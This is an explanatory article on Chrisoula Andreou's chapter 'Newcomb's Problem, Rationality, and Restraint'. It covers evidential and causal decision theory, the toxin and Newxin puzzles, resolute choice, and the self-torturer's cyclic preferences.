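# Chrisoula Andreou's "Newcomb's Problem, Rationality, and Restraint"

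## Newcomb's problem and the question the chapter asks

"Newcomb's Problem, Rationality, and Restraint" is an essay on practical reason, the part of philosophy about how people should choose and act. Its author, Chrisoula Andreou, is a professor of philosophy at the University of Utah. The essay came out in 2018 as chapter 2 (pages 42 to 54) of *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection of ten papers that Arif Ahmed of the University of Cambridge edited for Cambridge University Press.

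Newcomb's problem is a choice between taking one box and taking two, and philosophers have argued since 1969 about which is rational. Andreou uses it to ask the broader question of whether it can be rational to choose an option while knowing that another available option is better. She compares the problem with three other puzzles. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person can win a fortune merely by intending to drink something unpleasant. Warren Quinn's self-torturer earns money each time he turns up an electric current by an amount he can hardly feel. Andreou's own Newxin puzzle dates from 2008.

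Two reviewers of the volume word Andreou's question differently. Spencer, reviewing *Newcomb's Problem*, asks whether an agent may ever rationally choose the option that she knows for certain to be the worst available. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, asks whether rationality could require her to bring about an outcome that she disprefers to another she could have had. Gallow's wording is stronger because it concerns what rationality requires, not just what it permits. But it is also weaker, because a dispreferred option need not be the worst. Even the second-best of many options is dispreferred to the best. This second difference disappears in Newcomb's problem, which has only two options, but it matters for the self-torturer, who has a great many settings to choose from. Neither reviewer reports Andreou's answer.

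### The boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday, a predictor with a very good record of foreseeing such choices forecast what she would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all of this except what the forecast was.

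| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yesterday's forecast has already fixed the column. All she can do today is pick the row.

Gallow's retelling makes the cost of one-boxing easier to feel. An evil genius has given you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, which is yours to keep, and you must decide whether to hand her £1,000. If she predicted that you would pay, the cheque is for £1,000,000. If she predicted that you would not, it is for £1,000. Paying is evidence that you hold the larger cheque, but she wrote it long ago and your £1,000 cannot change it. Paying corresponds to one-boxing, since the one-boxer also gives up a sure thousand. Gallow's genius is right only about 60% of the time, but that is accurate enough for people who pay to end up richer on average than people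 who don't.

### Two ways of doing the sums

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. To calculate this value, she weights the act's payoff in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state given that she performs the act. In Gallow's notation, the value of an act A is the sum over all states S of Pr(S | A) × V(S & A), where V measures how desirable a situation is and the states are facts that the act does not causally affect.

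Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then the sums are:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

According to EDT, she should take one box, by a wide margin. One-boxing would still be better with a much less reliable predictor. Let r be the predictor's reliability. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000 × r is greater than 1,001,000, so the predictor has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. This threshold is so close to 50% because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

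According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The only change to the formula is that the plain probability Pr(S) replaces Pr(S | A). Her choice cannot influence what is in the opaque box, so she should use the same probability, q, for the million in both calculations.

- One box: q × $1,000,000
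- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of q, so the agent need not know q to compare them. With the 90% predictor, an agent who is sure that she will one-box should set q at 0.9, which makes one-boxing worth $900,000 and two-boxing worth $901,000. If she is sure that she will two-box, q is 0.1 and the options are worth $100,000 and $101,000. If she is evenly torn, q is 0.5 and they are worth $500,000 and $501,000.

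Both EDT figures appear in those pairs. The $900,000 is the figure for an agent who is confident that the million is there, and the $101,000 for one who is confident that it is not. A follower of EDT compares these two numbers because choosing one box is good evidence that the million is there. A follower of CDT thinks the comparison is a mistake, because the choice may be evidence of which situation the agent is in but cannot change that situation.

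The two theories disagree only if the choice is evidence about the prediction. José Luis Bermúdez, in the chapter before Andreou's, doubts that it ever would be for an ideal agent. As Gallow explains the argument, a person facing a realistic case can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about it, so Pr(S | A) equals Pr(S), and under EDT too she should keep the sure thousand. According to Spencer, the other contributors either argue or assume that Newcomb problems are possible.

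### Dominance, and knowing that an option is worse

The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance and does not require probabilities. One act dominates another if it turns out better whatever the facts outside one's control. In the table above, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is not. It dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column.

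The words "outside one's control" matter. A student might reason that she will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it, and that in either case going out tonight is more fun than revising. This is a bad argument for going out, because whether she passes depends partly on whether she revises. Two-boxers hold that their argument doesn't have this flaw, since the predictor set up the boxes yesterday.

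If they are right, the one-boxer knows that she would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains. So even though she does not know how much money she will get, she seems to know that her option is the worse one. Spencer is more careful, and describes ordinary one-boxing as only "arguably" a case of choosing an option known to be the worst. The clear case is a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Preston Greene, another contributor, defends a decision theory on which the agent should take one box even then. In Gallow's version, this means paying the genius £1,000 when you can see that your cheque is for only £1,000, so you go home with nothing.

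One way to resist the thought that the ordinary one-boxer chooses what she knows to be worse is to appeal to the nature of causation. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue in their chapter that, on a subjectivist view of causation, an agent who one-boxes causes, backwards in time, the million to be in the box. She therefore has control over whether it is there, and two-boxing no longer dominates. On an objectivist view she has no such control, but Price and Liu then find it "mysterious" why causation should decide what is rational. Spencer suggests an answer. If the actual value of an option is the value that would come about if the agent chose it, she can infer from the fact that two-boxing dominates that its actual value is higher, even though she doesn't know the actual value of either option. That gives a fairly exact sense to the claim that she knows one-boxing to be worse, though Spencer leaves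 open whether this account of actual value can be defended.

The other way is to accept EDT. A convinced evidentialist ranks one-boxing above two-boxing, by an expected $900,000 to $101,000 in the example, so by her own reckoning she isn't choosing a dispreferred option when she leaves the $1,000 behind. One-boxing therefore bears on Andreou's question mainly for people who find the dominance argument compelling and accept that two boxes would serve them better, but still suspect that a rational agent might take only one.

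Philosophers have never settled the matter. Nozick found that the people he asked split almost evenly, with each half "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from its 2020 poll of professional philosophers, show that of the 1,071 respondents who took up the question, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714, or two in five of everyone who completed the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Specialists are much less divided. Among 48 decision theorists in the same survey, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The group is small, but its preference for two boxes is strong, and a defender of one-boxing is arguing against most specialists.

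### Why one-boxing looks like restraint

The two-boxer's confidence rests on what we can call the standard picture of practical rationality, the view that a rational agent makes each choice according to what best serves her preferences at that point. She ranks her options and takes one that no other option beats. If this view is right, the answer to Andreou's question is no, because knowing that a better option is available is what makes a choice irrational.

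Andreou's short 2022 book, *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, begins with the difficulty that, on the standard picture, commitment can seem either redundant or irrational. A commitment takes some options "off the table". For example, because Andreou has committed herself to teaching a class in the morning, she puts aside the possibility of lifting weights instead. If teaching is the better option, she would choose it without the commitment, and if it is not, the commitment holds her to something worse. Resolute choice faces the same difficulty. It means carrying out a plan one had good reason to adopt, even when a different act would look better at the time.

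Spencer places Andreou's chapter on the less orthodox side of this debate. Most contributors to the volume take rationality to apply primarily to choices, while Andreou and Greene explore the rival view that it applies primarily to dispositions to choose. Taken as a single act, one-boxing forgoes $1,000. As a disposition it looks much better, since the predictor rewards people who have it, and one-boxers tend to end up richer. But an act is not necessarily rational just because it comes from a beneficial disposition. A defender of the standard picture will say that the agent should want to have been disposed to one-box when the prediction was made, but should still take both boxes now.

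Andreou uses "restraint" elsewhere to mean settling on a dispreferred option, for example to avoid a self-defeating series of choices. Such a series can arise when a person's preferences are cyclic, so that for every option there is another she prefers. One-boxing looks like restraint in this sense, because the agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and would like to have, even though taking it would not change what is in the other box.

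Gallow gives an example closer to ordinary temptation. Calvinists believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven and that nothing they do can alter the list. They also believe that resisting temptation is evidence that one's name is on it. A Calvinist who turns down a forbidden pleasure is showing restraint in the everyday sense and is also, in effect, taking one box. A dieter who turns down a second slice of cake appears to be doing much the same thing. But refusing enough slices will change the dieter's weight, whereas the Calvinist's restraint has no effect on whether she goes to heaven, and the one-boxer's has no effect on how much money is in the box.

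## The toxin puzzle and the Newxin puzzle

In the toxin puzzle, the agent knows whether she has won before she acts, whereas in Newcomb's problem she chooses before she finds out what is in the opaque box. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are then free to change your mind about drinking the toxin.

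Earning the money is harder than it looks. You would like to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then change your mind tomorrow, but if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink it. At most, Kavka remarks, you intend to intend. So perhaps you will have to drink it, which would be well worth doing for a million dollars. But by ten o'clock the money will either be there or not, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that. So you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink.

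The billionaire's terms in Kavka's puzzle rule out the obvious tricks. You can't give yourself a new reason to drink by arranging that, if you don't, a hitman will kill you or a contract will give everything you own to your least favourite political party. You also can't hire a hypnotist to implant the intention. And either you are the first contestant, or past winners drank less often than past losers. So you can't find the pattern you might hope for from Newcomb's problem, in which earlier contestants won only when they went on to drink.

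### Why the intention is hard to form

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. What I do tomorrow afternoon makes no difference to whether I have won.
2. So I will have no good reason to drink, and the pain gives me a substantial reason not to.
3. I know all this tonight.
4. I cannot intend to do what I believe I will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
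5. So I cannot form the intention, and I cannot win the money.

Step 4 is surprising because people form intentions all day long, usually without anything like a million-dollar incentive. Kavka defends it by arguing that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting that must come from the act itself or its consequences. If intentions were instead commands you give yourself, you could just give the command at midnight. But Kavka thinks the billionaire's offer gives you a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it. He compares this with belief. A large bribe won't make you believe that it is raining when you can see that it isn't, because evidence constrains what you can believe. Reasons for action constrain what you can intend in much the same way.

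He allows that the intention may be extremely difficult to form rather than impossible. Goldstein and Cave, in *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination and Newcomb's Puzzle*, point out that intending to do something does not logically guarantee doing it. Someone could therefore intend at midnight to drink the toxin, collect the million and then not drink. They call this outcome the jackpot and argue that a person might reach it by accident but could not reach it by reasoning. They compare it with finding the million in the opaque box and taking both boxes.

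In both problems, the agent most prefers the prize without the drawback, then the prize with the drawback, then neither, and finally the drawback without the prize. Whether or not she has won the prize, she does better by avoiding the drawback, so not drinking dominates drinking just as two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

### Judging the act by the plan

If Kavka is right, a perfectly rational agent misses out on a million dollars, even though she would gladly be ill for a day to get it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen both think something must be wrong with a theory of rationality that has this result. McClennen describes his 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, as a defense of "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

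Derek Parfit gives a more ordinary example of what troubles them. He imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at midnight, and the only driver nearby will rescue him if he pays a reward when they reach his home. Parfit cannot lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he won't pay once he is safe, so the driver will realize this and leave him there.

Gauthier and McClennen reject step 2. They agree that drinking the toxin will do the agent no good, but they think her decision the night before can still give her a reason to drink it. As Levy states it, the principle behind this view is roughly that if it is rational for me to intend to do something in the circumstances I expect, then it is rational for me to do it when those circumstances arise, whatever I prefer by then. If drinking is rational, step 4 no longer rules out intending to drink. Levy calls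 this arguably the most popular approach to the puzzle among philosophers.

Gauthier, whose "Assure and Threaten" (1994) is a main source for the view, compares whole courses of action. As Levy explains it, the agent should compare intending to drink and then drinking with never intending to drink. The first course brings a million dollars and a day of pain, while the second brings neither, so she should adopt the first. Intending to drink and then changing her mind would be better still, but Gauthier doesn't count it as a course of action because nobody can coherently plan it.

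He also holds that an agent should reconsider a plan only if she has reason to believe that carrying it out will leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. With a million dollars in the bank, the drinker clearly has no such reason, so she should drink. But she should pour the toxin away if she learned in the morning that it causes permanent paralysis, or that the scanner had missed her intention and the money had not arrived.

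McClennen's theory of resolute choice requires the agent to have actually made a resolve. According to Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013), the resolute chooser works out which plan has the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor, because what counts when she acts is how good the plan was when she made the resolve. So she must have considered the plan beforehand, judged it best, and committed to it.

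For both philosophers, then, it can be rational to choose a dispreferred option. In the afternoon, the agent would rather keep the million and stay well, which she can do by not drinking. But the answer to Andreou's question is less clear if we ask it in Gallow's terms, about an outcome the agent could have had instead. The evening before, no plan she could sincerely adopt led to the million without the illness. A planner can therefore say that the drinker gets the best outcome any plan could have given her. A defender of the standard picture will reply that she is choosing in the afternoon, when she can still get a better outcome by not drinking.

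### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Levy agrees that it is rational to intend to drink, but denies that this makes drinking rational. His main argument applies Gauthier's own standard to the act of drinking. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative. If we judge drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, it is plainly irrational. To avoid this result, Gauthier would have to show that an act is rational if it belongs to a rational course of action, and Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work. Believing this might well benefit the agent by helping her form the intention, but that does not make it true. Levy concludes that a rational course of action can have an irrational part.

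Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that in both puzzles a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. On his view, the reward in the toxin puzzle is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem can have a reason to intend to take one box, since a good predictor may detect the intention, without having any reason to leave the $1,000 behind when the boxes are in front of her. Two-boxers can welcome this view because it explains why one-boxing seems attractive without implying that it is rational.

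Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also sees the likeness but draws a different conclusion. He argues that both drinking the toxin and taking one box can be rational within causal decision theory. He uses models in which the agent also represents how her own beliefs, desires and intentions cause her to act.

Burgess's distinction is hard to deny, but it does not help anyone win the money. If step 4 is true, an agent who fully accepts that she has no reason to drink cannot form the intention, however good her reason for forming it. Levy concludes only that Gauthier's argument fails to show that she could form it, which leaves Kavka's conclusion open. Gauthier and McClennen will see this as the original problem over again.

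The distinction also fits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem. The billionaire pays for an intention, whatever the agent goes on to do, whereas Newcomb's predictor tries to forecast an act. Greene argues that intentions matter to a predictor only as clues to what the person will do, and that they are poor clues if she is likely to change her mind. So a predictor could reward someone who had never formed any intention about the matter, provided he could tell how she would choose.

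### The Newxin puzzle

That possibility matters for Andreou's own puzzle, whose name combines "Newcomb" and "toxin". Andreou (2008), in *The Newxin puzzle*, begins with the complaint that, on the standard picture, being rational sometimes prevents people from succeeding. Some philosophers want to revise the picture to keep rationality and success closer together, and she cites works including Gauthier's 1994 paper and McClennen's "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (1997). She argues that their approach leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested.

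Greene describes Newxin puzzles as open Newcomb problems in which the agent has no forewarning of the prediction. In an open problem, the agent learns what the predictor did before she chooses. One such puzzle is Greene's modified version of James Joyce's Newcomb story. On Monday, a rich psychologist who is very good at predicting people stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. He tells you that on Friday he put $1 million in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the $1,000, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. You check your balance on your phone before you choose.

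| | Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle | Newxin puzzle, as Greene describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wins the large prize | A forecast that she will pass up the smaller one | An intention to drink | A forecast that she will pass up the smaller one |
| Does she know whether she has won when she acts? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could she have made a plan beforehand? | Usually not | Yes | No |

Suppose you see the million in your account. Accepting the $1,000 would only make you richer, so under CDT you should accept it. You should also accept it under EDT, because once you have seen the balance, your choice gives you no further evidence about it. An evidentialist who takes one box in the ordinary problem can deny that she is choosing an option she disprefers, but she can't deny this if she refuses the $1,000 here. Still, the people who find a million in their accounts tend to be those who would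 refuse the $1,000.

The toxin drinker could at least say that she was carrying out her plan, but you have no plan, because the psychologist made his prediction on Friday, before you had ever heard of him. Greene points out that resolute choice without a prior resolve gives the same advice as the standard picture, which is to take the money. People who follow that advice will usually find their accounts empty. Greene concludes more generally, citing Andreou's article, that rules requiring an actual commitment sometimes lead to worse results than rules that don't.

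The argument for a more radical revision seems to start from the toxin case. If drinking the toxin is rational because people who reason that way do better, then refusing the psychologist's $1,000 should be rational too, since people who would refuse it also do better. This would be so even though no earlier intention or resolve supports refusing. Gauthier and McClennen, who wanted to show that a rational agent sticks to her plans, would then have to say that she also acts as if she were following plans she never made. Andreou's claim is about where their approach leads, so a reader could take it as a reason either to accept the more radical revision or to reject the approach.

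### What a planner could answer

A planner could refuse to go further, on the grounds that plans give people reasons and a person without a plan has no such reason. The agent on Monday has been unlucky. If she had heard about the psychologist on Thursday, she would have resolved to refuse the money and would probably be rich. But defenders of the standard picture have a similar excuse. Frank Arntzenius and his colleagues argue that when rational people lose out in such cases, the fault lies in their inability to bind themselves in advance, not in their rationality. Greene replies that people who could charm the predictor would do well too, and nobody thinks that the rest lose out because they lack charm. If a planner can blame a lack of forewarning, it's hard to see why the standard maximizer can't blame an inability to bind herself, and in that case Gauthier and McClennen lose their original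 complaint against the standard picture.

McClennen hints at a different answer in a footnote to his 1990 book. He suggests that what the agent would have resolved, had she considered the matter earlier, may be relevant even if she never made a resolve. This supports refusing the $1,000, but only if "earlier" means before Friday, because at any time after the prediction the best plan is to take the money. Greene finds the same gap in Gauthier's 1986 theory, which requires an agent to follow the plan that was best at some earlier time but doesn't specify which time.

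Christopher Meacham closes the gap in a 2010 paper, though he does not explicitly endorse the theory he constructs. An agent who follows it chooses a strategy that covers every decision problem she might ever face, and judges that strategy by her initial credences, roughly the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about her situation. The value of a strategy CS is the sum over all possible worlds w of ic(w : CS) × u(w), where ic gives the initial credences and u the utility of each world. The theory is precise and can make refusal rational without forewarning, but it is very different from the idea that a person should do what she decided to do.

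The case is harder for the planner when you check your phone and find no million. By Gauthier's test, if the million is there, you should stick to your plan and refuse the $1,000, because refusing leaves you far richer than you would probably have been without the plan. If the million is missing, you should give up the plan and accept, because refusing leaves you with nothing when you could have had $1,000. But the psychologist can make either prediction about someone who reasons this way and be right. If he predicts that she will refuse, he deposits the million, she sees it, and she refuses. If he predicts that she will accept, he deposits nothing, she sees that, and she accepts. His accuracy therefore does nothing to ensure that she gets the million.

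An accurate predictor has a reason to deposit the money only if the agent would refuse the $1,000 even when she can see that the account is empty. The success-first approach in Greene's (2018) *Success-First Decision Theories* supports refusing even then. Gauthier's test does not, because it allows her to drop a plan that has left her worse off.

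## The self-torturer, temptation and rational restraint

The puzzles so far all involve someone who rewards people for what they intend or how they are likely to choose. Quinn's self-torturer, who first appeared in a 1990 article, gets into trouble just by doing what he prefers each week, with no predictor or brain scanner involved.

The self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000, which is excruciating. Once a week he may try and compare all the settings. The dial then returns to its previous position, and he either leaves it there or moves it up by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting. The steps are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, though he can between settings that are far apart. If he advances every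 week, he will reach the top setting after about nineteen years, when he will have $10 million and be in agony.

### How the preferences form a cycle

In her entry on such problems, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), which she revised in 2025, Andreou sets out what the self-torturer wants. Of any two neighbouring settings, he would rather stop at the higher one, because it feels the same and comes with another $10,000. But he would also rather stop at 0 than at 1,000, because he doesn't want to live in excruciating pain even for a great fortune. If "<" means "is less preferred than", his preferences look like this:

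0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever he prefers x to y and y to z, he also prefers x to z. If the self-torturer's preferences were transitive, he would prefer 2 to 0, then 3 to 0, and eventually 1,000 to 0, which he does not. Rational preferences must be transitive on what Matthew Adler (2025) calls the "classical model" in his review of Andreou's 2023 book *Choosing Well*. The model also requires them to be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options. The self-torturer's preferences are not rational on this model because they are not transitive.

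On the standard picture, an agent should take an option that no other option beats, but the self-torturer has no such option. At any setting from 0 to 999 he would prefer to be one step higher, and at 1,000 he would prefer to be at 0. So wherever he stops, he would prefer another setting. In any given week, though, he has only two options and can easily take the one he prefers. If he does so every week, he ends up at 1,000.

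Cycles can also arise in ordinary choices with only a few options. Andreou imagines Jay, who has three job offers. Job A is very stimulating but badly paid, B is fairly stimulating and decently paid, and C is dull but very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C because each time the extra pay is too small to make up for the duller work. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the dullness.

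Quinn thought that telling people with such preferences to get better ones would be too easy on theorists and too hard on the self-torturer, who only wants money and comfort, and Andreou agrees. If they are right, it must sometimes be rational to settle on an option even though one prefers another that is available, because a rational person could face a choice where this is true of every option.

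### Temptation without a change of mind

Johanna Thoma (2018) explains in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality* that writers on choice over time usually understand temptation as a temporary shift in preferences. For example, someone prefers saving for retirement to spending until she has the money, then prefers to spend it, and later regrets doing so. Andreou argues that people can be tempted into a bad result without any such shift. The self-torturer always prefers the next setting to the present one, and always prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. His case is harder in one respect, because he has no earlier, calmer preferences to put ahead of his present ones.

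Andreou had been publishing on temptation for more than a decade when her chapter on Newcomb's problem came out. Philosophie.ch lists a 2005 article on harmful addictions and habits and a 2006 article called "Temptation and Deliberation". In *Choosing Well* she describes how people eat too much, save too little and damage the environment through steps that each seem trivial, even though, as she writes, "big stuff is made of small stuff".

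This makes it hard to say when the self-torturer goes wrong, because no single turn of the dial ruins his life. Sergio Tenenbaum, who has written about such cases with Diana Raffman, thinks that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who fails to write a book may have wasted many hours, none of which would have made the difference by itself. Andreou (2023), *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, casts some doubt on this conclusion, drawing on an article she published in 2014. A person who turns on the oven can be making a cake at that moment, even if the kitchen burns down before there is any cake. Similarly, the would-be author may be frittering away her life during an hour that does no harm by itself, and that larger activity may make her irrational during that hour. By the same reasoning, the self-torturer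 could be irrational while turning the dial, even though that turn hardly matters.

Restraint, in Andreou's sense, would mean stopping at some setting while still preferring the next one. One way to do this is to make a plan and stick to it. Timothy Luke Williamson (2024), in *Managing Temptation*, finds a rule for this in Andreou's 2022 book. An agent may depart from her plan for a certain kind of reason only if she could act on that kind of reason every time and still reach an acceptable outcome. Suppose the self-torturer has planned to stop at 50. "One more step would get me $10,000 and no pain I can feel" is a reason to go to 51, but it is an equally good reason to go to 52, and so on up to 1,000. So he should not depart from his plan for that reason.

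Andreou's 2024 article "Micromanagement and Poor Self-Control" uses the same structure to explain failures of self-control. On the usual view, a person with poor self-control gives in to a force within her that she doesn't identify with, such as a craving. Andreou thinks some people are fully in control but manage themselves badly, by making a sensible plan and then second-guessing it too often. Williamson's example is a man who plans to stop playing a video game after ten days and write a paper, but plays for thirty. Every day he prefers one more day of play, though he would much rather write the paper than play for the whole month.

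Williamson doubts that this does away with the alien force. A person who judges her acts by her plans may be glad that she likes the game, but she can't be glad that this makes her drop a good plan. So she must regard the desire as alien insofar as it has that effect. This is a fair point about anyone who takes planning seriously, and Williamson concludes that we need both explanations. But his objection is about why people fail to stop, and he agrees with Andreou that they should.

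### Good, great and terrible settings

The self-torturer also needs to know where to stop. For every setting, there is another he prefers, so it would be hard to explain from his preferences alone why stopping at 1,000 is worse than stopping at 50.

Andreou solves this by distinguishing two ways people respond to options. They form preferences by comparing options with one another, which she calls a relational response, and they place options in appraisal categories such as "terrible", "good" or "great", which she calls a categorial response. The self-torturer's preferences are circular, but his categorial appraisals don't have to be. He might find the low settings bad or satisfactory, the middle ones good or even great, and the high ones worse and worse until they are terrible. He can therefore aim for a setting in the highest category even though he has no most preferred setting.

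Andreou proposes that if there are options that no other option beats, only those are acceptable. If there are none, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. So if every setting is either bad or terrible, the self-torturer may stop at a bad one, but if some settings are good, he may not stop at one that is merely satisfactory. She disagrees with Tenenbaum, who thinks an acceptable option is one that is good enough. Suppose the self-torturer finds 0 satisfactory and 20 great. Tenenbaum's standard seems to let him stay at 0, and Andreou asks why anyone should settle for satisfactory when great is available.

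The word "squarely" is there because the categories have vague edges. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, points out that no single step can take the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to one that is merely okay, since he would then presumably prefer the lower setting. He therefore can't use the categories to decide which advance to refuse. They apply to the whole series of choices, and he has to make sure it ends somewhere in the top range. If 20 and 21 are both clearly great, he may stop at 20 while preferring 21.

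Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, quotes a passage from *Choosing Well* that describes the requirement as avoiding "an unnecessarily low appraisal category". That wording dates from 2023, but Andreou drew the distinction between the two kinds of response in 2015, in slightly different terms. So she had the basic idea when she wrote the 2018 chapter, though the book's full set of principles came later.

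On this account, it can be rational in some cases to choose a dispreferred option. The self-torturer who stops at 20 knows that he would rather be at 21, but he has not chosen the worst option or anything close to it. He also has an excuse that the one-boxer lacks, because whichever setting he chose, there would be another he preferred.

### Whether there is a best place to stop

Mark Budolfson sets out a reply on behalf of what he calls choice theory, the standard theory on which preferences must not be cyclic. According to this reply, the self-torturer is wrong to prefer every setting to the one before. Money matters less to people the more of it they have, so the first $10,000 does more for him than the five-hundredth, while each extra bit of current does him some harm. The payments are worth more than the harm at first and less later, so he should stop at the last setting where the payment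 still outweighs the harm.

Suppose that the nth payment adds 100/n units to his well-being and each increase in current reduces it by 0.9 units. The 111th payment is worth 0.901 units, just enough to make up for the increase in current, but the 112th is worth only 0.893. He should therefore stop at 111. If he goes on to 1,000, he gains about 749 units from the payments and loses 900 from the current, so he would have done better to stay at 0. He has the same reason as before to prefer 0 to 1,000, but his preferences don't form a cycle. If he stops at 111, he is not showing restraint in Andreou's sense, since he prefers that setting to every other.

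Budolfson compares this with the way economists find the best level of pollution. A little pollution may be worth what society gains from it, but at some point another unit does more harm than good. The value curve would also explain Andreou's categories, because the great settings are the ones near its top.

The argument depends on whether an increase in current that the self-torturer can't feel harms him. If none of the increases did, it is hard to see how a thousand of them could add up to agony. But he also doesn't seem to be making a mistake when he compares two settings that feel the same and prefers the one with the extra $10,000. Budolfson supports this second point with his own case, in which you start at the best setting, know that it is the best, and have a single chance to go up one step for $10,000. Even then, taking the money might seem rational, because the money is a significant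 gain and the extra pain is insignificant.

So it could be rational to prefer the next setting even if the current one is best. Budolfson suggests explaining this with the principle that it is rational to prefer one option to another if it is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any. One objection is that someone who follows this principle at every step will end up at 1,000. Andreou can answer that, given her categories, he would stop before then. But she also holds that rationality advises against choosing an option when one that is better for the person is available. It then seems odd to say that he may rationally prefer the worse one. According to Budolfson, she argues in the book that the two claims are compatible.

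Another of his doubts affects both sides. The self-torturer can sample every setting before he starts, but he can't know what it is like to live with that much pain, or how far the money would make up for it. He may recognise the great settings only after he has passed most of them. So even if he should stop at the best setting, or in the highest category, telling him to do so is not very useful.

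### Whether preferences alone could rule out the bad endings

Andreou claims that without categories, any setting in the self-torturer's cycle would be as permissible as any other. Thoma disagrees. She accepts that cyclic preferences may be rational and that we should judge whole series of choices, but she argues that judging them this way lets us rule out the bad endings with preferences alone.

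Andreou uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 in work on tournaments. Option Y covers option X if the agent prefers Y to X and to every option to which she prefers X. The rule forbids choosing an option that another available option covers.

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, and then swaps B for C. She prefers A to C strongly enough to pay, say, $1 to swap C for A. She now has A again but is $1 poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, because someone could keep offering them until she had no money left.

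The agent now has four possible endings: A, B, C, and A minus $1. It is natural to assume that she prefers both A and B to A minus $1. Here is how A and A minus $1 do against the rest:

| Compared with | A | A minus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| B | Dispreferred | Dispreferred |
| C | Preferred | Preferred |
| Each other | Preferred | Dispreferred |

A does just as well as A minus $1 against B and C, and she prefers A to A minus $1. So A covers A minus $1, and the rule forbids her to end up with it. The rule allows the other three options. B does not cover A, for example, because she prefers A to C but doesn't prefer B to C. She will still have to settle for a dispreferred option, because for each of the three there is another option she prefers.

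The rule also seems to work for the self-torturer. He prefers 20 to 1,000, and he should also prefer 20 to any other agonising setting that he prefers 1,000 to, so 20 covers 1,000. The rule seems to exclude setting 0 as well. Setting 1 feels the same and pays $10,000 more, so he should prefer it to every painful setting that he prefers 0 to. Thoma expects the permitted settings to be among those that Andreou would call good or great.

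Thoma's rule does better than categories in one kind of case. If A, B, C and A minus $1 are all great, an agent who ends up with A minus $1 instead of A has lost a dollar without dropping to a lower category. Andreou covers this case with a separate principle, which forbids ending up with an option that differs from another available option in only one respect and is dispreferred in that respect. Thoma can find no case in which the categories clearly do better. An agent might prefer something she finds merely okay to something she finds great, but then she seems to have made a mistake in one of the two judgements.

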